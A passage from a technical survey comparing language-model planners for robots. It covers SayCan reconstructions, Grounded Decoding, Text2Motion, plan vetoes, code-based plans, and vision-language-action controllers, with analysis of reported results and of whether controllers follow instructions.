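where $C$ is the cosine similarity and $P$ is the average log probability of the phrase's tokens. A step now needs both likely wording and a close match to score well. With example corrections, this raised correctness to 49.63% in VirtualHome and 50.00% on Spot. Without the examples, it helped in VirtualHome but lowered correctness on Spot from 31.67% to 23.33%. The new rule still doesn't prevent silent substitution.

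CAPE relies on engineers to list the preconditions of every skill. It also assumes that a skill always works once its preconditions are met, so it can't recover when the gripper misses the can. Inner Monologue can detect a missed grasp but doesn't explain why a skill was impossible. A robot in a real kitchen would probably need both kinds of feedback.

### How later studies rebuilt SayCan

The version of SayCan in the CAPE comparison is quite different from the one Ahn and colleagues tested. VirtualHome has no learned value functions, so Raman and colleagues used the simulator's exact checks of whether an action is possible. This gives SayCan perfect affordance information in one sense, but only as yes-or-no answers, while the original scores can also favour an easy skill over a difficult one.

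The reconstruction of SayCan also couldn't score all of the more than 50,000 actions in this version of VirtualHome, so the language model first wrote a step in its own words. The program then scored only the 500 actions closest to that step and up to 1,000 others that involved the same objects. An action that doesn't resemble the step, such as standing up before walking, may therefore be left out.

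The VirtualHome plans from the reconstructed SayCan were all executable, but annotators judged only 28.89% correct. Raman and colleagues explain that the affordance checks often left the planner stuck with actions that were possible but didn't help. For example, if a robot is sitting down, the checks rule out "walk to shoes". The robot should stand up first, but the language model isn't given the reason walking is impossible and may give "stand up" a very low score. SayCan then chooses another possible action. An error message solves this by making "stand up" a likely continuation.

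The researchers also tested a version with imperfect affordances, in which each check had a 6% chance of being wrong. They got this number by multiplying the 16% of SayCan's plans that were wrong by the 35% of errors due to affordances. But this gives the share of instructions that failed because of an affordance error, not the error rate of a single check, and each plan depends on many checks. With a list of 1,500 actions, a 6% error rate means about 90 checks are wrong at every step. The version's lower correctness in VirtualHome, 22.59%, is therefore not a good estimate of how the original SayCan would do there.

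In VirtualHome, step matching without any feedback produced more correct plans than the reconstructed SayCan. SayCan did better in the test on the Spot robot, which involved only 14 kinds of skill and about nine objects per room. Scoring may work better when the list of possible actions is short, and generation when it is long, but the two tests also differ in many other ways.

Choi and colleagues based their planner on SayCan's prompt and scoring but left out the affordance scores. They also replaced full scoring with constrained generation, which is faster because the model writes one skill label instead of scoring every label on the list. The model writes the label token by token, and the program allows only tokens that continue at least one listed label, so the result is always a valid skill.

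Constrained generation can choose a different skill from full scoring. Suppose "find" has a probability of 0.5 as the first word and "done" has 0.4, but the probability of "find" is divided among many objects, so the most likely label that starts with it, "find a sponge", gets only 0.15. Full scoring chooses "done", while constrained generation chooses "find" and cannot go back. In one test with a 6-billion-parameter model, constrained generation was about 19 times as fast as full scoring and achieved slightly more of the goals (24.80% compared with 21.65%).

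| Study | Skills the planner scored | Source of the affordance scores |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, Inner Monologue | The kitchen robot's skills | Learned value functions for manipulation, as in SayCan |
| Raman and colleagues | Up to 1,500 VirtualHome actions, preselected for each step | Exact checks by the simulator |
| Choi and colleagues | 214 skills in one simulator, about 352 in another | None |

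Only the Inner Monologue comparison tests the original design on a real robot. In the other studies, a low score for "SayCan" may reflect how the researchers rebuilt it.

### Results with other language models

Choi and colleagues tested models from several families, with up to 175 billion parameters. Larger models generally did better, but GPT-3, the best of the models that scored the skill list, completed only 21.36% of the ALFRED tasks. On a second set of tasks, such as setting a table or loading a dishwasher, it met 40.82% of the individual goals.

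OpenAI's interface didn't let the researchers restrict GPT-4's tokens, so they couldn't test it in the same way. Instead, they put the list of skills in the prompt and had GPT-4 write the whole plan. It completed 40.38% of the ALFRED tasks, nearly twice as many as GPT-3, but achieved only 34.17% of the goals in the second set. GPT-3.5, which also wrote its plans, did worse than GPT-3 on both. Since the model and the method changed together, these results can't show whether generation or scoring is better.

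Feedback from the program about why a step had failed didn't help every model. With it, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters completed 50 of 208 ALFRED tasks instead of 45, but the 13-billion-parameter version completed 37 instead of 44. Both changes are small enough to be chance, but Choi and colleagues suggest that the smaller model may be unable to learn replanning from a few examples.

Further training made a much larger difference. After training on similar tasks, an older Llama model with 30 billion parameters raised its success rate on ALFRED from 13.66% to 60.08%. But its success rate on the second set of tasks fell from 32.22% to 10.38%. A planner trained for one home and one set of skills may therefore do worse than one without that training when either changes.

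All of these models date from 2023 or earlier. GPT-5's large lead over GPT-4o in the TaskGround tests suggests that newer models are much better at writing plans. Those tests don't show how well GPT-5 would score a list of skills, and commercial interfaces that hide a model's probabilities make this difficult to test. A researcher could run the comparison with a recent open-weight model, using the same prompt and skill library for both methods and testing each with and without affordance scores.

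## Tasks a fixed skill set cannot cover, and ways to extend it

A robot that plans from a fixed list of skills can fail to cover a task in three ways. It may lack the skill. It may have the skill, but no label on the list fits the request. Or the list may have to be so long that scoring every label takes too much time. Generating steps as text helps with the last two problems, but it can't give the robot a skill it hasn't learned, such as wiping a table.

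### A missing skill, a missing label and a long list

Adding "wipe the counter" to SayCan's skill list would change its plan for a spill, but the robot still could not wipe the counter because its controller has never learned the movement.

The same robot had skills for moving one object near another, but the team left the labels for those skills out of the planner's list for the main tests. If a user had asked the robot to put the apple next to the Coke can, the closest label would have been "put down the apple", which doesn't specify a place. Labels can also be too coarse. If there are two Coke cans on the counter, "pick up the coke can" fits both, so the planner can't specify the open one.

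Lists become long when a skill involves more than one object. With 50 objects, "put X on Y" gives 50 × 49 = 2,450 labels. SayCan scores all of them at every step, including many absurd ones such as "put the plate on the grape". A plan with five such steps, plus a final round to choose "done", takes six rounds and 14,700 label scores. With 100 objects, there are 9,900 labels. With 50 objects and a skill that involves three of them, such as "put X on Y next to Z", there are 117,600.

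A program can avoid some of this computation because many labels begin with the same words. If each object's name is a single token, one run of the language model on "put the apple on the" gives the probabilities of all 49 possible endings, so 50 runs are enough to score all 2,450 labels exactly. Longer names need more runs, and the model has to return its full set of next-token probabilities. The program can also skip computing many affordance scores. No affordance score exceeds 1, so a label can't have the highest product if its language score is lower than the best product found so far.

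### Adding drawers to SayCan

Adding a skill's label to a library is much easier than getting a robot to perform the skill reliably, as the drawer skills that Ahn and colleagues added to SayCan show. The new labels did not make plans for other instructions any worse, and SayCan planned all 21 drawer requests correctly, but the robot completed only 33% of them.

Drawer tasks need long plans. To bring someone rice chips from a drawer, the one-armed robot has to open the drawer, take out the chips, put them on the counter, close the drawer and pick up the chips again. Driving to the drawer and delivering the chips bring the total to about eight skills. If all eight were equally reliable, a 33% success rate for the whole plan would mean that each one worked about 87% of the time. A skill that works fairly well by itself can therefore be too unreliable for a long plan.

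Ahn and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the range and capabilities of the underlying skills, and they illustrate this with failed attempts by the robot.

### Multiplying the scores at every token

SayCan multiplies a language score and an affordance score for each finished label. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Grounded Decoding*, do the multiplication at every token instead, while the language model is still generating the command. For an instruction $i$, a state $s$ and the tokens generated so far, the program chooses the next token as

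$$w_n = \arg\max_{w}\; p_{\text{LLM}}(w \mid w_1, \dots, w_{n-1}, i)\; p_G(w_1, \dots, w_{n-1}, w \mid s).$$

The grounding function $p_G$ scores how well the text so far, including the new token, fits the scene and the robot's abilities. The program appends the chosen token and repeats the calculation until it chooses a token that ends the command, such as a full stop. The controller then carries out the command.

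Suppose a robot has to stack some blocks, and the text so far is "pick up the". These scores are invented:

| Next word | Situation | Language probability | Grounding score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "green" | No green block on the table | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.009 |
| "red" | Another block is on top of it | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| "yellow" | Free to pick up | 0.20 | 0.90 | **0.180** |

The program chooses "yellow" without scoring any complete commands. The amount of computation depends on the number of tokens in the command, not the number of possible commands.

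Huang and colleagues report a kitchen case in which a user asked for a fruit and a soda that wasn't Coke. The language model gave "grapefruit soda" a probability of about 0.82 and "pepsi" about 0.11. An object detector gave grounding scores of 0 for "grapefruit soda" and 13.6 for "pepsi", and the robot's plan included the Pepsi. A score of 13.6 can't be a probability, so the balance between the language model and the detector depends on how engineers scale the detector's output.

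**The assumptions behind the formula.** The goal is to find the command $W$ that is most probable given both the instruction and the state. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(W \mid s, i) = \frac{p(s, i \mid W)\; p(W)}{p(s, i)}.$$

Huang and colleagues assume that the state and the instruction are independent once the command is known. This lets them split $p(s, i \mid W)$ into $p(s \mid W)\,p(i \mid W)$, and applying Bayes' rule to each part gives

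$$p(W \mid s, i) = \frac{p(s)\,p(i)}{p(s, i)} \cdot \frac{p(W \mid i)}{p(W)} \cdot p(W \mid s).$$

They also assume that the state and the instruction are independent when the command is unknown, which makes the first fraction equal to 1. Finally, they assume that all commands are equally probable beforehand, so $p(W)$ is a constant. This leaves a language term and a grounding term:

$$p(W \mid s, i) \propto p(W \mid i)\; p(W \mid s).$$

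The request and the robot's surroundings need not be independent when the command is unknown, because the first fraction is the same for every command and so does not affect which one is chosen. Given the command, they are only roughly independent. For example, a request to deal with some broken glass implies that there is glass on the floor, which the command "fetch the broom" does not.

The assumption of equal probabilities matters most, because language models give common phrases much higher probabilities than rare ones, whatever the request. Without this assumption, the formula would keep the ratio $p(W \mid i) / p(W)$, which Holtzman and colleagues use to correct for surface form competition. Grounded Decoding drops this correction, so it still favours commands with common wording, as SayCan does.

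There is another approximation in the step from whole commands to tokens. For a command of $N$ tokens, the formula becomes

$$\prod_{n=1}^{N} p_{\text{LLM}}(w_n \mid w_1, \dots, w_{n-1}, i)\; p_G(w_1, \dots, w_n \mid s).$$

Each grounding score covers all the text so far, so an object named early affects every later factor. Suppose naming a doubtful object halves the grounding score. In a ten-token command, an object named at the fourth token halves seven factors and divides the total by 128, while one named at the last token only halves it. This doesn't affect greedy search, which keeps only the best token at each position, because all the options share the same earlier factors. But it can distort beam search, which keeps several partial commands and compares their totals.

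The grounding function has to score an incomplete command such as "pick up" before the text names an object. Huang and colleagues want this score to be high if the robot can pick up anything, and to fall once the text names an object it can't pick up. If "pick up" scored low just because it is incomplete, the program would rarely choose it.

Ordinary controllers learn from complete commands, but the team also trained theirs on fragments. In a simulated tabletop test, they used CLIPort, a network that takes an image and a command and rates each point in the image as a place to pick something up or put it down. They trained it on 50,000 demonstrations of commands such as "pick up [x] and place it on [y]", and also on shortened versions such as "pick up [x]". In a simulated maze, they hid parts of the training commands, so "go to red" could refer to a red key or a red door.

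### Results and cost of Grounded Decoding

The tabletop test had 20 tasks, with 20 trials each. OpenAI's InstructGPT generated the commands for all the planners. The first column of results below is for a version of CLIPort with no planner, trained on full instructions for ten of the tasks.

| Tasks | CLIPort alone | Language model, no grounding | Grounded, greedy search | Grounded, beam search |
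|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging letters, seen tasks | 40% | 20% | 43% | 57% |
| Blocks and bowls, seen tasks | 62% | 35% | 60% | 77% |
| Packing boxes, seen tasks | 28% | 11% | 79% | 78% |
| Arranging letters, new tasks | 10% | 19% | 37% | 41% |
| Blocks and bowls, new tasks | 10% | 28% | 44% | 50% |

The grounded planners did better than the plain language model in every row. CLIPort alone did fairly well on some tasks from its training but completed only 10% of the new ones. The grounded planners also did worse on new tasks, though the drop was smaller.

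The largest gain came from the box-packing tasks, and much of it has little to do with the robot's abilities. In most of these tasks, the robot had to avoid knives and red boxes. A grounding function enforced this by scoring any command that contained "red" or "knife" close to zero. The plain language model had no such rule, and its prompt included examples of putting food in a red box and packing a knife. The result shows that engineers can add a rule without retraining the language model, but not that the model plans better with grounding. A word-based rule also fails easily when the planner can choose its own wording, since a command that said "blade" instead of "knife" would pass.

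A rule can also favour some commands without banning the others. To represent a user's preferences, the team gave commands that mentioned a preferred object five times the score of other commands, so the planner could still choose something else if the language model strongly favoured it.

The maze experiment ran 100 trials for each method. Grounding helped most on the hardest tasks, which had vague instructions and took over 100 movements. The plain language model solved 54% of these tasks, compared with 78% for grounding with greedy search and 88% for grounding with beam search. The plain model already solved 96% of the easiest tasks.

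Huang and colleagues also compared the method with SayCan, counting the tokens that the language model had to process:

| Method | Success rate | Tokens, relative to greedy search |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded Decoding, greedy search | 50% | 1 |
| Grounded Decoding, beam search | 60% | 4.3 |
| SayCan | 64% | 113.7 |

The Grounded Decoding paper describes its method as two orders of magnitude more efficient than SayCan, with comparable performance. With greedy search, the method is about that efficient, but its success rate is 14 percentage points lower than SayCan's. With beam search, it comes within 4 points of SayCan's success rate and uses about 26 times fewer tokens. Part of this saving might disappear if SayCan reused computation across skill labels that begin with the same words.

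The test on a real kitchen robot kept the fixed skill list. The language model first wrote a sentence about what it would bring, such as "I will find the [pepsi] and the [apple]". The program used the object detector only for the bracketed words, and SayCan's scoring then chose the skills. On requests that named the objects, this system and ordinary SayCan both planned 85% correctly and completed 57%. On requests such as "Bring me a fruit", the new system planned 58% correctly and completed 44%, while SayCan planned 33% and completed 25%. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of writing the sentence from that of using the detector, so the sentence may have helped even without the detector. The kitchen results therefore support adding scene information to a generated explanation, while the evidence for generating whole commands comes from simulation.

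### Checking a whole sequence

SayCan and Grounded Decoding both check whether a step is possible now, but a possible step can still make a later one impossible. *Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia et al., 2023) gives the example of a robot that has to get two primary-coloured objects onto a rack. A red object is already there, and a blue one is out of reach. The robot can pick up a hook, pull the blue object closer, pick it up and place it on the rack, but only if it grips the hook in the right place.

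Suppose the robot can grip the hook at either of two points, with these invented chances of success:

| Skill | Easy grip | Awkward grip |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the hook | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Pull the blue object closer | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Pick up the blue object | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Place it on the rack | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Whole sequence | 0.16 | **0.65** |

A planner that considers only the next skill chooses the easy grip, which makes the whole plan much less likely to succeed. The label "pick up the hook" doesn't specify a grip, so rewording the plan wouldn't help.

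Text2Motion chooses these details for all the skills together. Let $a_t$ stand for the details of skill $t$, such as a grasp position or a pulling distance. Each skill has a value network $Q_t$ that estimates its chance of success, and another network predicts the state it will leave behind. For a plan with $H$ skills, the program looks for the details that maximise the expected value of

$$\prod_{t=1}^{H} Q_t(s_t, a_t),$$

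where $s_1$ is the robot's present state and the later states are predictions.

The language model can supply the sequences in two ways. It can write several complete plans for the program to check, but Lin and colleagues found that this fails when many plans are plausible and only a few are physically feasible. It can also propose a few next skills at a time, five in the experiments that Agia's thesis describes. The program checks whether each skill is feasible, keeps the one with the highest product of language and feasibility scores, predicts the resulting state and prompts the model for more. Text2Motion combines both methods, and the robot doesn't move until the program has found a complete plan.

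The program also has to detect when a plan is finished. Most of SayCan's errors on long tasks came from choosing "done" too early. Text2Motion instead has the language model translate the instruction into conditions that software can check, such as every dish being in the sink. A plan that moves only one of two dishes is then unfinished, even if its text is likely and its movements are easy. But if the model gets the conditions wrong, the program will check for the wrong result.

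On a set of tabletop problems with abstract goals, many steps, and skills that depend on one another, Text2Motion succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 13% for earlier planners based on language models. Lin and colleagues chose problems that expose the weakness of planning one skill at a time, so the 13% doesn't describe how such planners do on ordinary errands. Text2Motion requires the position of every relevant object in advance and, for each skill, a network that predicts what the skill will do.

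SayCanPay also extends SayCan, adding a cost term and a search over sequences of actions. The cost term can help the planner choose the quicker of two equally sensible and feasible plans. Shorter plans are also often more reliable, because fewer skills can fail. These additions help a planner make better use of its skills, but by themselves they add no skills or labels. Search can also make a long list of labels more of a problem, because it may score the whole list for several partial plans. A search that keeps three partial plans and scores all 2,450 labels for each one needs 7,350 scores per step.

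### Generating several plans and rejecting the bad ones

A program can also let a model write complete plans freely, then discard those that break a rule. Ramesh and Huang (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, had vision-language models write 12 candidate plans for each of 15 simulated scenes, five of which had added obstacles. A plan could apply six skills (pick, place, push, pour, open and close) to objects in the scene.

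The program rejected a plan outright if it failed any of three checks:

- The plan has to follow the required format and use only the six skills.
- Every object it names has to exist in the scene.
- The arm has to be able to reach every position that the skills require.

If no plan passes, the program chooses none, and engineers decide whether the robot should try again or ask for help. This avoids the silent substitution that can happen in step matching.

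The program then ranks the remaining plans by further checks, such as how far the gripper stays from obstacles and whether each skill's preconditions hold when the plan reaches it. It converts every result to a number between 0 and 1. If $p_v$ are the ordinary results, $c_k$ are the safety results, and $w_v$ and $\lambda_k$ are positive weights, the score is

$$S = \sum_v w_v \log p_v + \sum_k \lambda_k \log c_k.$$

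The paper has a minus sign before the second sum, but it should be a plus to match the accompanying explanation. A minus would reward unsafe plans, since the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative. This is SayCan's rule with more factors and with exponents that control how much each one counts, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers.

The benefit for robot plans was small. A plan had to reach the goal and keep a safe distance from fragile objects and obstacles:

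| Model that wrote the plans | First plan was successful and safe | Selected plan was successful and safe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 12 of 15 scenes | 13 of 15 |
| InternVL3-38B | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Pixtral-12B | 12 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

These models' first plans were already good, so there was little to gain. Every change in the table is a difference of one scene. The software also checked the plans symbolically, without running them on a robot. With Qwen, choosing at random among the plans that passed the three checks gave only 11 good plans, so rejecting invalid plans was not enough. Ranking the plans only by whether their preconditions held did as well as the full score for three models, and better for Pixtral, with 13 good plans instead of 11. A second language model set the weights for each task, but equal weights gave the same overall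 results.

Generating more plans helps only if they differ. Suppose each plan has a 20% chance of being good. If 12 plans are independent, the chance that at least one is good is 1 − 0.8<sup>12</sup>, or about 93%. If they are all the same, the chance is still 20%. Gemma wrote 12 identical plans in 13 of the 15 scenes, so the program had only one distinct plan to choose from in those scenes. With Qwen, two scenes had no safe plan among the 12, so no ranking method could have selected one.

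### Programs and function calls

The six skills in these plans work like functions in a computer program. Each has a fixed name, and the planner fills in its arguments, such as which object to pick up. One function, `put(x, y)`, can replace all 2,450 labels for putting one object on another. Arguments can also be numbers, so a planner can specify a movement of 3 centimetres or any other distance, while no list of labels could include every possible distance.

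A planner can write these calls one at a time or combine them in a program. Ramesh and Huang note that *Code as Policies* and *ProgPrompt* (both 2023) have the language model write executable code. For a request to put every block in the bowl of the same colour, a model might write:

```
for block in visible_blocks():
    put(block, find_bowl(colour(block)))
```

These two lines work whether there are three blocks or thirty. SayCan would need a separate round of scoring for each block. A program can also check conditions, such as whether a drawer is closed before opening it, and do arithmetic, such as finding the midpoint between two cups.

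The model can write any program, but the robot moves only when the program calls a function that engineers have supplied. If the model writes `wipe(table)` and no such function exists, the software can report an error without having to infer which other action was intended. Programs are therefore a compromise between the two designs, because the list of functions fixes the basic movements while the model chooses how to combine them.

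Valid code can still be a bad plan. The call `pick("cup")` is valid even when the cup is out of reach, and the program contains no affordance score unless an engineer provides a function for it. If the seventh call names an object that isn't there, the robot may carry out the first six before the error appears. Checking the whole program before the robot moves, as Ramesh and Huang do with their plans, catches the wrong name early, but it can't predict that the gripper will slip.

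### Which limits each method removes

| Method | Missing skill | Missing label | List too long to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Decoding | Remains | Removed for commands that the controller and grounding function can handle | Removed |
| Text2Motion | Remains, but skills can work together in new ways | Partly removed, because the program chooses details such as the grip | Removed, because the program checks only a few proposals |
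| Several plans with vetoes | Remains | Partly removed, because skills take objects as arguments | Removed |
| Programs and function calls | Remains | Partly removed, because arguments can specify objects, places and distances | Removed |

Text2Motion comes closest to adding an ability. With it, a robot that can pick, pull and place can use a hook to fetch something beyond its reach without being taught the whole task. But it still couldn't pour a drink unless engineers trained the controller further or used one that already accepts a wide range of commands.

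When a robot fails at a request, an engineer can find out whether the planner or the controller is responsible by bypassing the planner and giving the controller a clear command for the missing step. If the robot carries out the command reliably, the planner needs a better label or a way to generate one. If the robot fails, adding a label will only produce more plans the robot can't complete, as happened with the drawers.

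## Free-form steps carried out directly by a learned controller

A robot doesn't need a list of skills if its controller is a vision-language-action model, which takes sentences as input. The planner writes "pick up the plate", and the controller uses those words and the camera images to move the arm. No program has to match the step to a skill label or turn it into a function call. The controller accepts any sentence, but its training determines whether the robot does what the sentence describes.

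Several systems released before 2025, including RT-H (2024), used a high-level policy to send short commands to a learned controller. Systems released since 2025 can handle much longer and vaguer requests.

### What the planner writes and how often

*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the company Physical Intelligence that clears tables, makes sandwiches and picks groceries from a shelf. Its planner, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, receives the user's request and the camera images and writes a command such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". It writes a new command every second, or immediately if the user says something. The planner can also add a reply, which the robot speaks aloud and the program removes before the command reaches the controller. The controller, π0, started from the same vision-language model and learned to output movements.

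Two months later, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, put the planner and the controller into a single network. The network first writes the next step, using four cameras, and then outputs movements for that step. For an instruction $i$, an observation $o$ (the images and joint positions), a step text $\ell$ and a series of movements $a$, the probabilities factor as

$$p(a, \ell \mid o, i) = p(a \mid o, \ell)\; p(\ell \mid o, i).$$

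The first factor doesn't contain $i$, so the movements depend on the written step and not on the user's request. If a user asks the robot to clear the cups but leave the plates, and the network writes "pick up the plate", the part that moves the arm can't correct the mistake.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, describes a system with two separate models, a planner and a controller, that both write text. The planner, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, can search the web, and it checks whether a step has succeeded before writing the next one. If a user asks the robot to pack a suitcase for London, the planner looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, then writes "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The controller breaks this step down before it moves, first into "pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe" and sometimes into single motions such as "move the gripper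 to the left". The planner's steps can therefore be coarser than Hi Robot's, which generally last one to three seconds.

Google DeepMind has kept this division in newer versions. The Gemini Robotics 2 family, released on 30 July 2026, uses a reasoning model to plan tasks lasting several minutes, and separate models for movement (Google DeepMind, 2026). *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) already lists a further version, Gemini Robotics 2.5.

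### How the planner learns the controller's wording

Physical Intelligence trained its planners to write the same kind of text that its controllers had learned from. For Hi Robot, operators steered the robots through whole tasks. The team then cut the recordings into short skills and labelled each one. The controller learned to produce the recorded movements from the images and the label.

The planner learned from the same labels, but it also needed examples of what a user might say. The team gave a large vision-language model the images and the label "pick up the lettuce" and prompted it to write a request that could have led to that step, such as "Can you add some lettuce for me?" The generated data added new requests but no new steps, so the planner learned to turn many different requests into the wording of the existing labels.

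Black and colleagues also labelled the steps in their recordings by hand, and they had expert users direct the robot through household tasks by giving the trained controller one step command at a time. These sessions supplied only about 11% of the planning examples for the mobile robots, but performance was significantly worse without them. They may have helped because the users could see how this particular controller responded to each command.

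Both teams tried replacing the trained planner with a general-purpose model. They gave GPT-4o (for Hi Robot) or GPT-4 (for π0.5) a list of the most common step labels and asked it to choose among them. This baseline, which Shi and colleagues liken to an advanced version of SayCan, did badly in both studies. GPT-4o sometimes called every object a plate or a spoon, and it once told the robot to "pick up bermuda triangle", which shows that a model given a list of steps in its prompt can still produce one that isn't on the list.

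These results are weak evidence against fixed lists, because the trained planners had learned from the robots' data and the general models had not. Neither team reports the fair comparison, which would restrict its own planner to the list and so change only whether the planner can write steps that aren't on it.

The other approach is to make the controller understand a wider range of wording. Hansen and Xu, in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, write that their planner can hand movement over to any vision-language-action model. The planner may never have encountered the controller's training labels, so the controller has to cope with unfamiliar phrasing. Hu and colleagues found that this ability is easy to damage. When they trained a small controller further on demonstrations from the same simulator they used for testing, it became the worst of their three controllers under a planner, especially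 on long tasks. They suggest that the extra training made it less able to follow slight rephrasings of the same instruction.

### Results with and without the written step

Shi and colleagues ran 20 trials per task for each method. An evaluator blinded to the method judged what share of the planner's commands fitted both the request and the scene. Hi Robot's accuracy on this measure averaged more than 40% above GPT-4o's. Hi Robot also led in the number of objects that ended up in the right place.

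To test the effect of the written step, the team trained the controller on the same generated requests and ran it without a planner. It often went back to clearing everything off the table, even when the user had asked for "only the yellowish things". A planner trained without the generated requests gave commands that suited the images, but it ignored remarks such as "this is not trash".

The π0.5 experiments separate the effect of writing a step from the effect of having trained on steps. All versions used the full controller's way of producing movements and worked in mock homes that were absent from the training data:

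| Version | Step labels in training | Who writes the step during the task |
|---|---|---|
| Full π0.5 | Yes | The network |
| Implicit | Yes | Nobody |
| No step data | No | Nobody |
| GPT-4 | Yes | GPT-4, from a list of common labels |
| Human | Yes | An expert |

The full version did best, followed by the implicit version and then the human expert. The version without step data did significantly worse, and GPT-4 came last. Black and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit comes from learning to predict steps during training, even if the robot never writes one afterwards. Writing the steps also helped, but it explains only part of the gap between the full version and the one without step data.

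The separate planner made a bigger difference on harder tasks. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* tested eight long tasks, such as sorting rubbish by local rules or putting blocks in a drawer in nine steps. The controller alone, writing its own short reasoning, had a progress score of at most 44%. With Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as planner, the system often scored close to 80%. Several of these tasks required a web search, which the controller couldn't do, so the gap doesn't measure only the value of written steps.

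### Planner errors and controller errors

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* also sorts the failures on these long tasks by cause. The report compares its own planner with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, and uses the same controller for both:

| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or wrong instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Step ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
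| Controller did not complete the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Failures fell by 22.5 points, and better planning accounts for 16.5 of those. With the better planner, planning and movement caused equally many failures. Wrong plans and badly timed steps together accounted for 13 of the remaining 22 points. Controller failures fell from 13% to 9% even though the controller stayed the same. The better planner may have written commands that were easier to carry out, or the difference could be chance.

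Another way to separate the two kinds of error is to have a person write the steps. When an expert did this for Hi Robot, the controller worked almost flawlessly, and Shi and colleagues conclude that most failures came from the planner. In the same test of π0.5, however, the trained planner beat the expert. A person understands the task better than the model but may not know which wording the controller handles best. Performance with human commands is therefore not always an upper limit on what a planner could achieve.

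Hu and colleagues' results also suggest that the controller often limits performance. Three Gemini models of different sizes did about equally well as planners when allowed to reason before answering, but a larger controller did consistently better than a small one, probably because it followed instructions more accurately.

### How open the set of skills is

A free-form system has no list of skills, but only some sentences have a reliable effect. For a state $s$ and a required success rate $\tau$, the effective skill set can be defined as

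$$E_\tau(s) = \{\ell : P(\text{the robot does what } \ell \text{ describes} \mid s, \ell) \ge \tau\}.$$

With $\tau = 0.9$, the set of usable instructions contains every sentence that works at least nine times in ten from that state. It may contain thousands of sentences and still cover few behaviours, since "pick up the plate", "grab the plate" and "take the plate" are three sentences for the same behaviour. Whereas an engineer can read SayCan's list of skills and test each one, this set has no list, so the only way to find out whether a sentence belongs to it is to try it.

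Training data give some idea of how large the set could be. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Black and colleagues state how many different step texts their recordings contained. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of training sets for vision-language-action models that found fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique. If "unique" means different sentences, 50,000 recordings would contain fewer than 1,000 different instructions, not far from SayCan's 551 labels.

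The number of sentences doesn't fully measure what a controller can do, because it can also combine what it has learned. Black and colleagues tested this by having a robot put one of five unfamiliar objects in a drawer. They placed the requested object further away than the others, so a robot that didn't understand the instruction should have chosen correctly only about 20% of the time. In one version the objects were a funnel, a pill bottle, a grill lighter, an ordinary lighter and safety goggles. The robots' training data contained none of these categories.

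The robot became better at choosing the requested object as the team added training data from more homes, up to 104 locations. It improved faster on familiar categories than on new ones. Leaving out the web data, which included captioned images and questions about pictures, made it significantly worse with new objects. Steps can therefore name a fairly wide range of objects, since the controller can learn from the web what something like a funnel is.

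Web data is less helpful for teaching a robot new words for movements, because web pages contain no recordings of a robot's joints. The four main household tasks in the π0.5 tests, such as making a bed and putting dishes in the sink, were also in the training data, although the homes were new. The π0.5 robot could wipe up a spill in an unfamiliar kitchen, which SayCan's robot could not. This is an advance in the controller, and a list-based planner could use the same skill if "wipe the spill" were on its list.

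Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) claim that *π0.7* improves on earlier controllers, which they say often struggled even with instructions from their own training data unless engineers retrained them for the specific task. Their model has about 5 billion parameters and learned from more varied instructions. It can load a sweet potato into an air fryer, which they present as a new task composed of known skills. A person first talked the robot through the task step by step, and the team could then train a planner on those commands. The robot can therefore perform a new task without new demonstrations of the movements, but only if the controller already responds properly to each command.

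### Whether controllers follow the words

A robot can complete a task without using the instruction at all. During training, a controller learns to give the recorded movements a high probability, $p(a \mid o, \ell)$. Suppose every scene in the training data comes with only one instruction. The images then determine the instruction, and

$$p(a \mid o, \ell) = p(a \mid o).$$

A controller that ignores the text fits such data as well as one that uses it. Ignoring the text causes failures only when two instructions call for different movements in the same scene.

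This makes tests of rephrasing hard to interpret. If success stays high after someone rewords the instruction, the controller may have understood the new wording, or it may never have depended on the old one. Removing the instruction distinguishes the two cases. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) did this on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, by replacing every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) altered the instructions instead. The two tests used different controllers, but their results follow a similar pattern:

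| Group of LIBERO tasks | π0 with an add-on, told to "do something" | OpenVLA-OFT, altered instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 79.0% | 80.5% |
| Object | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Goal | 5.4% | 53.2% |
| Long | 69.4% | 87.0% |

In the Goal group, all ten tasks start from the same scene, so the robot needs the instruction to know which one to do. A robot that picked a task at random and carried it out perfectly would succeed 10% of the time. In the other groups, the scene reveals most of what the robot has to do. The scores in the first column are for π0 with the paper's own method for steadier language guidance, and plain π0 might score differently. Still, an average over all four groups, 62.5% here, can hide a nearly complete failure to identify the task.

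Controllers differ widely in how well they cope with altered wording. In *LIBERO-Plus*, the original OpenVLA succeeded in 23.0% of the trials with altered instructions and its successor OpenVLA-OFT in 79.5%. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 83.86% for a newer controller, ABot-M0, which reached 96.75% on the standard tasks, but notes that this does not demonstrate an understanding of all variations in language. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, states that many of the models tested in LIBERO-Plus largely ignore the instruction.

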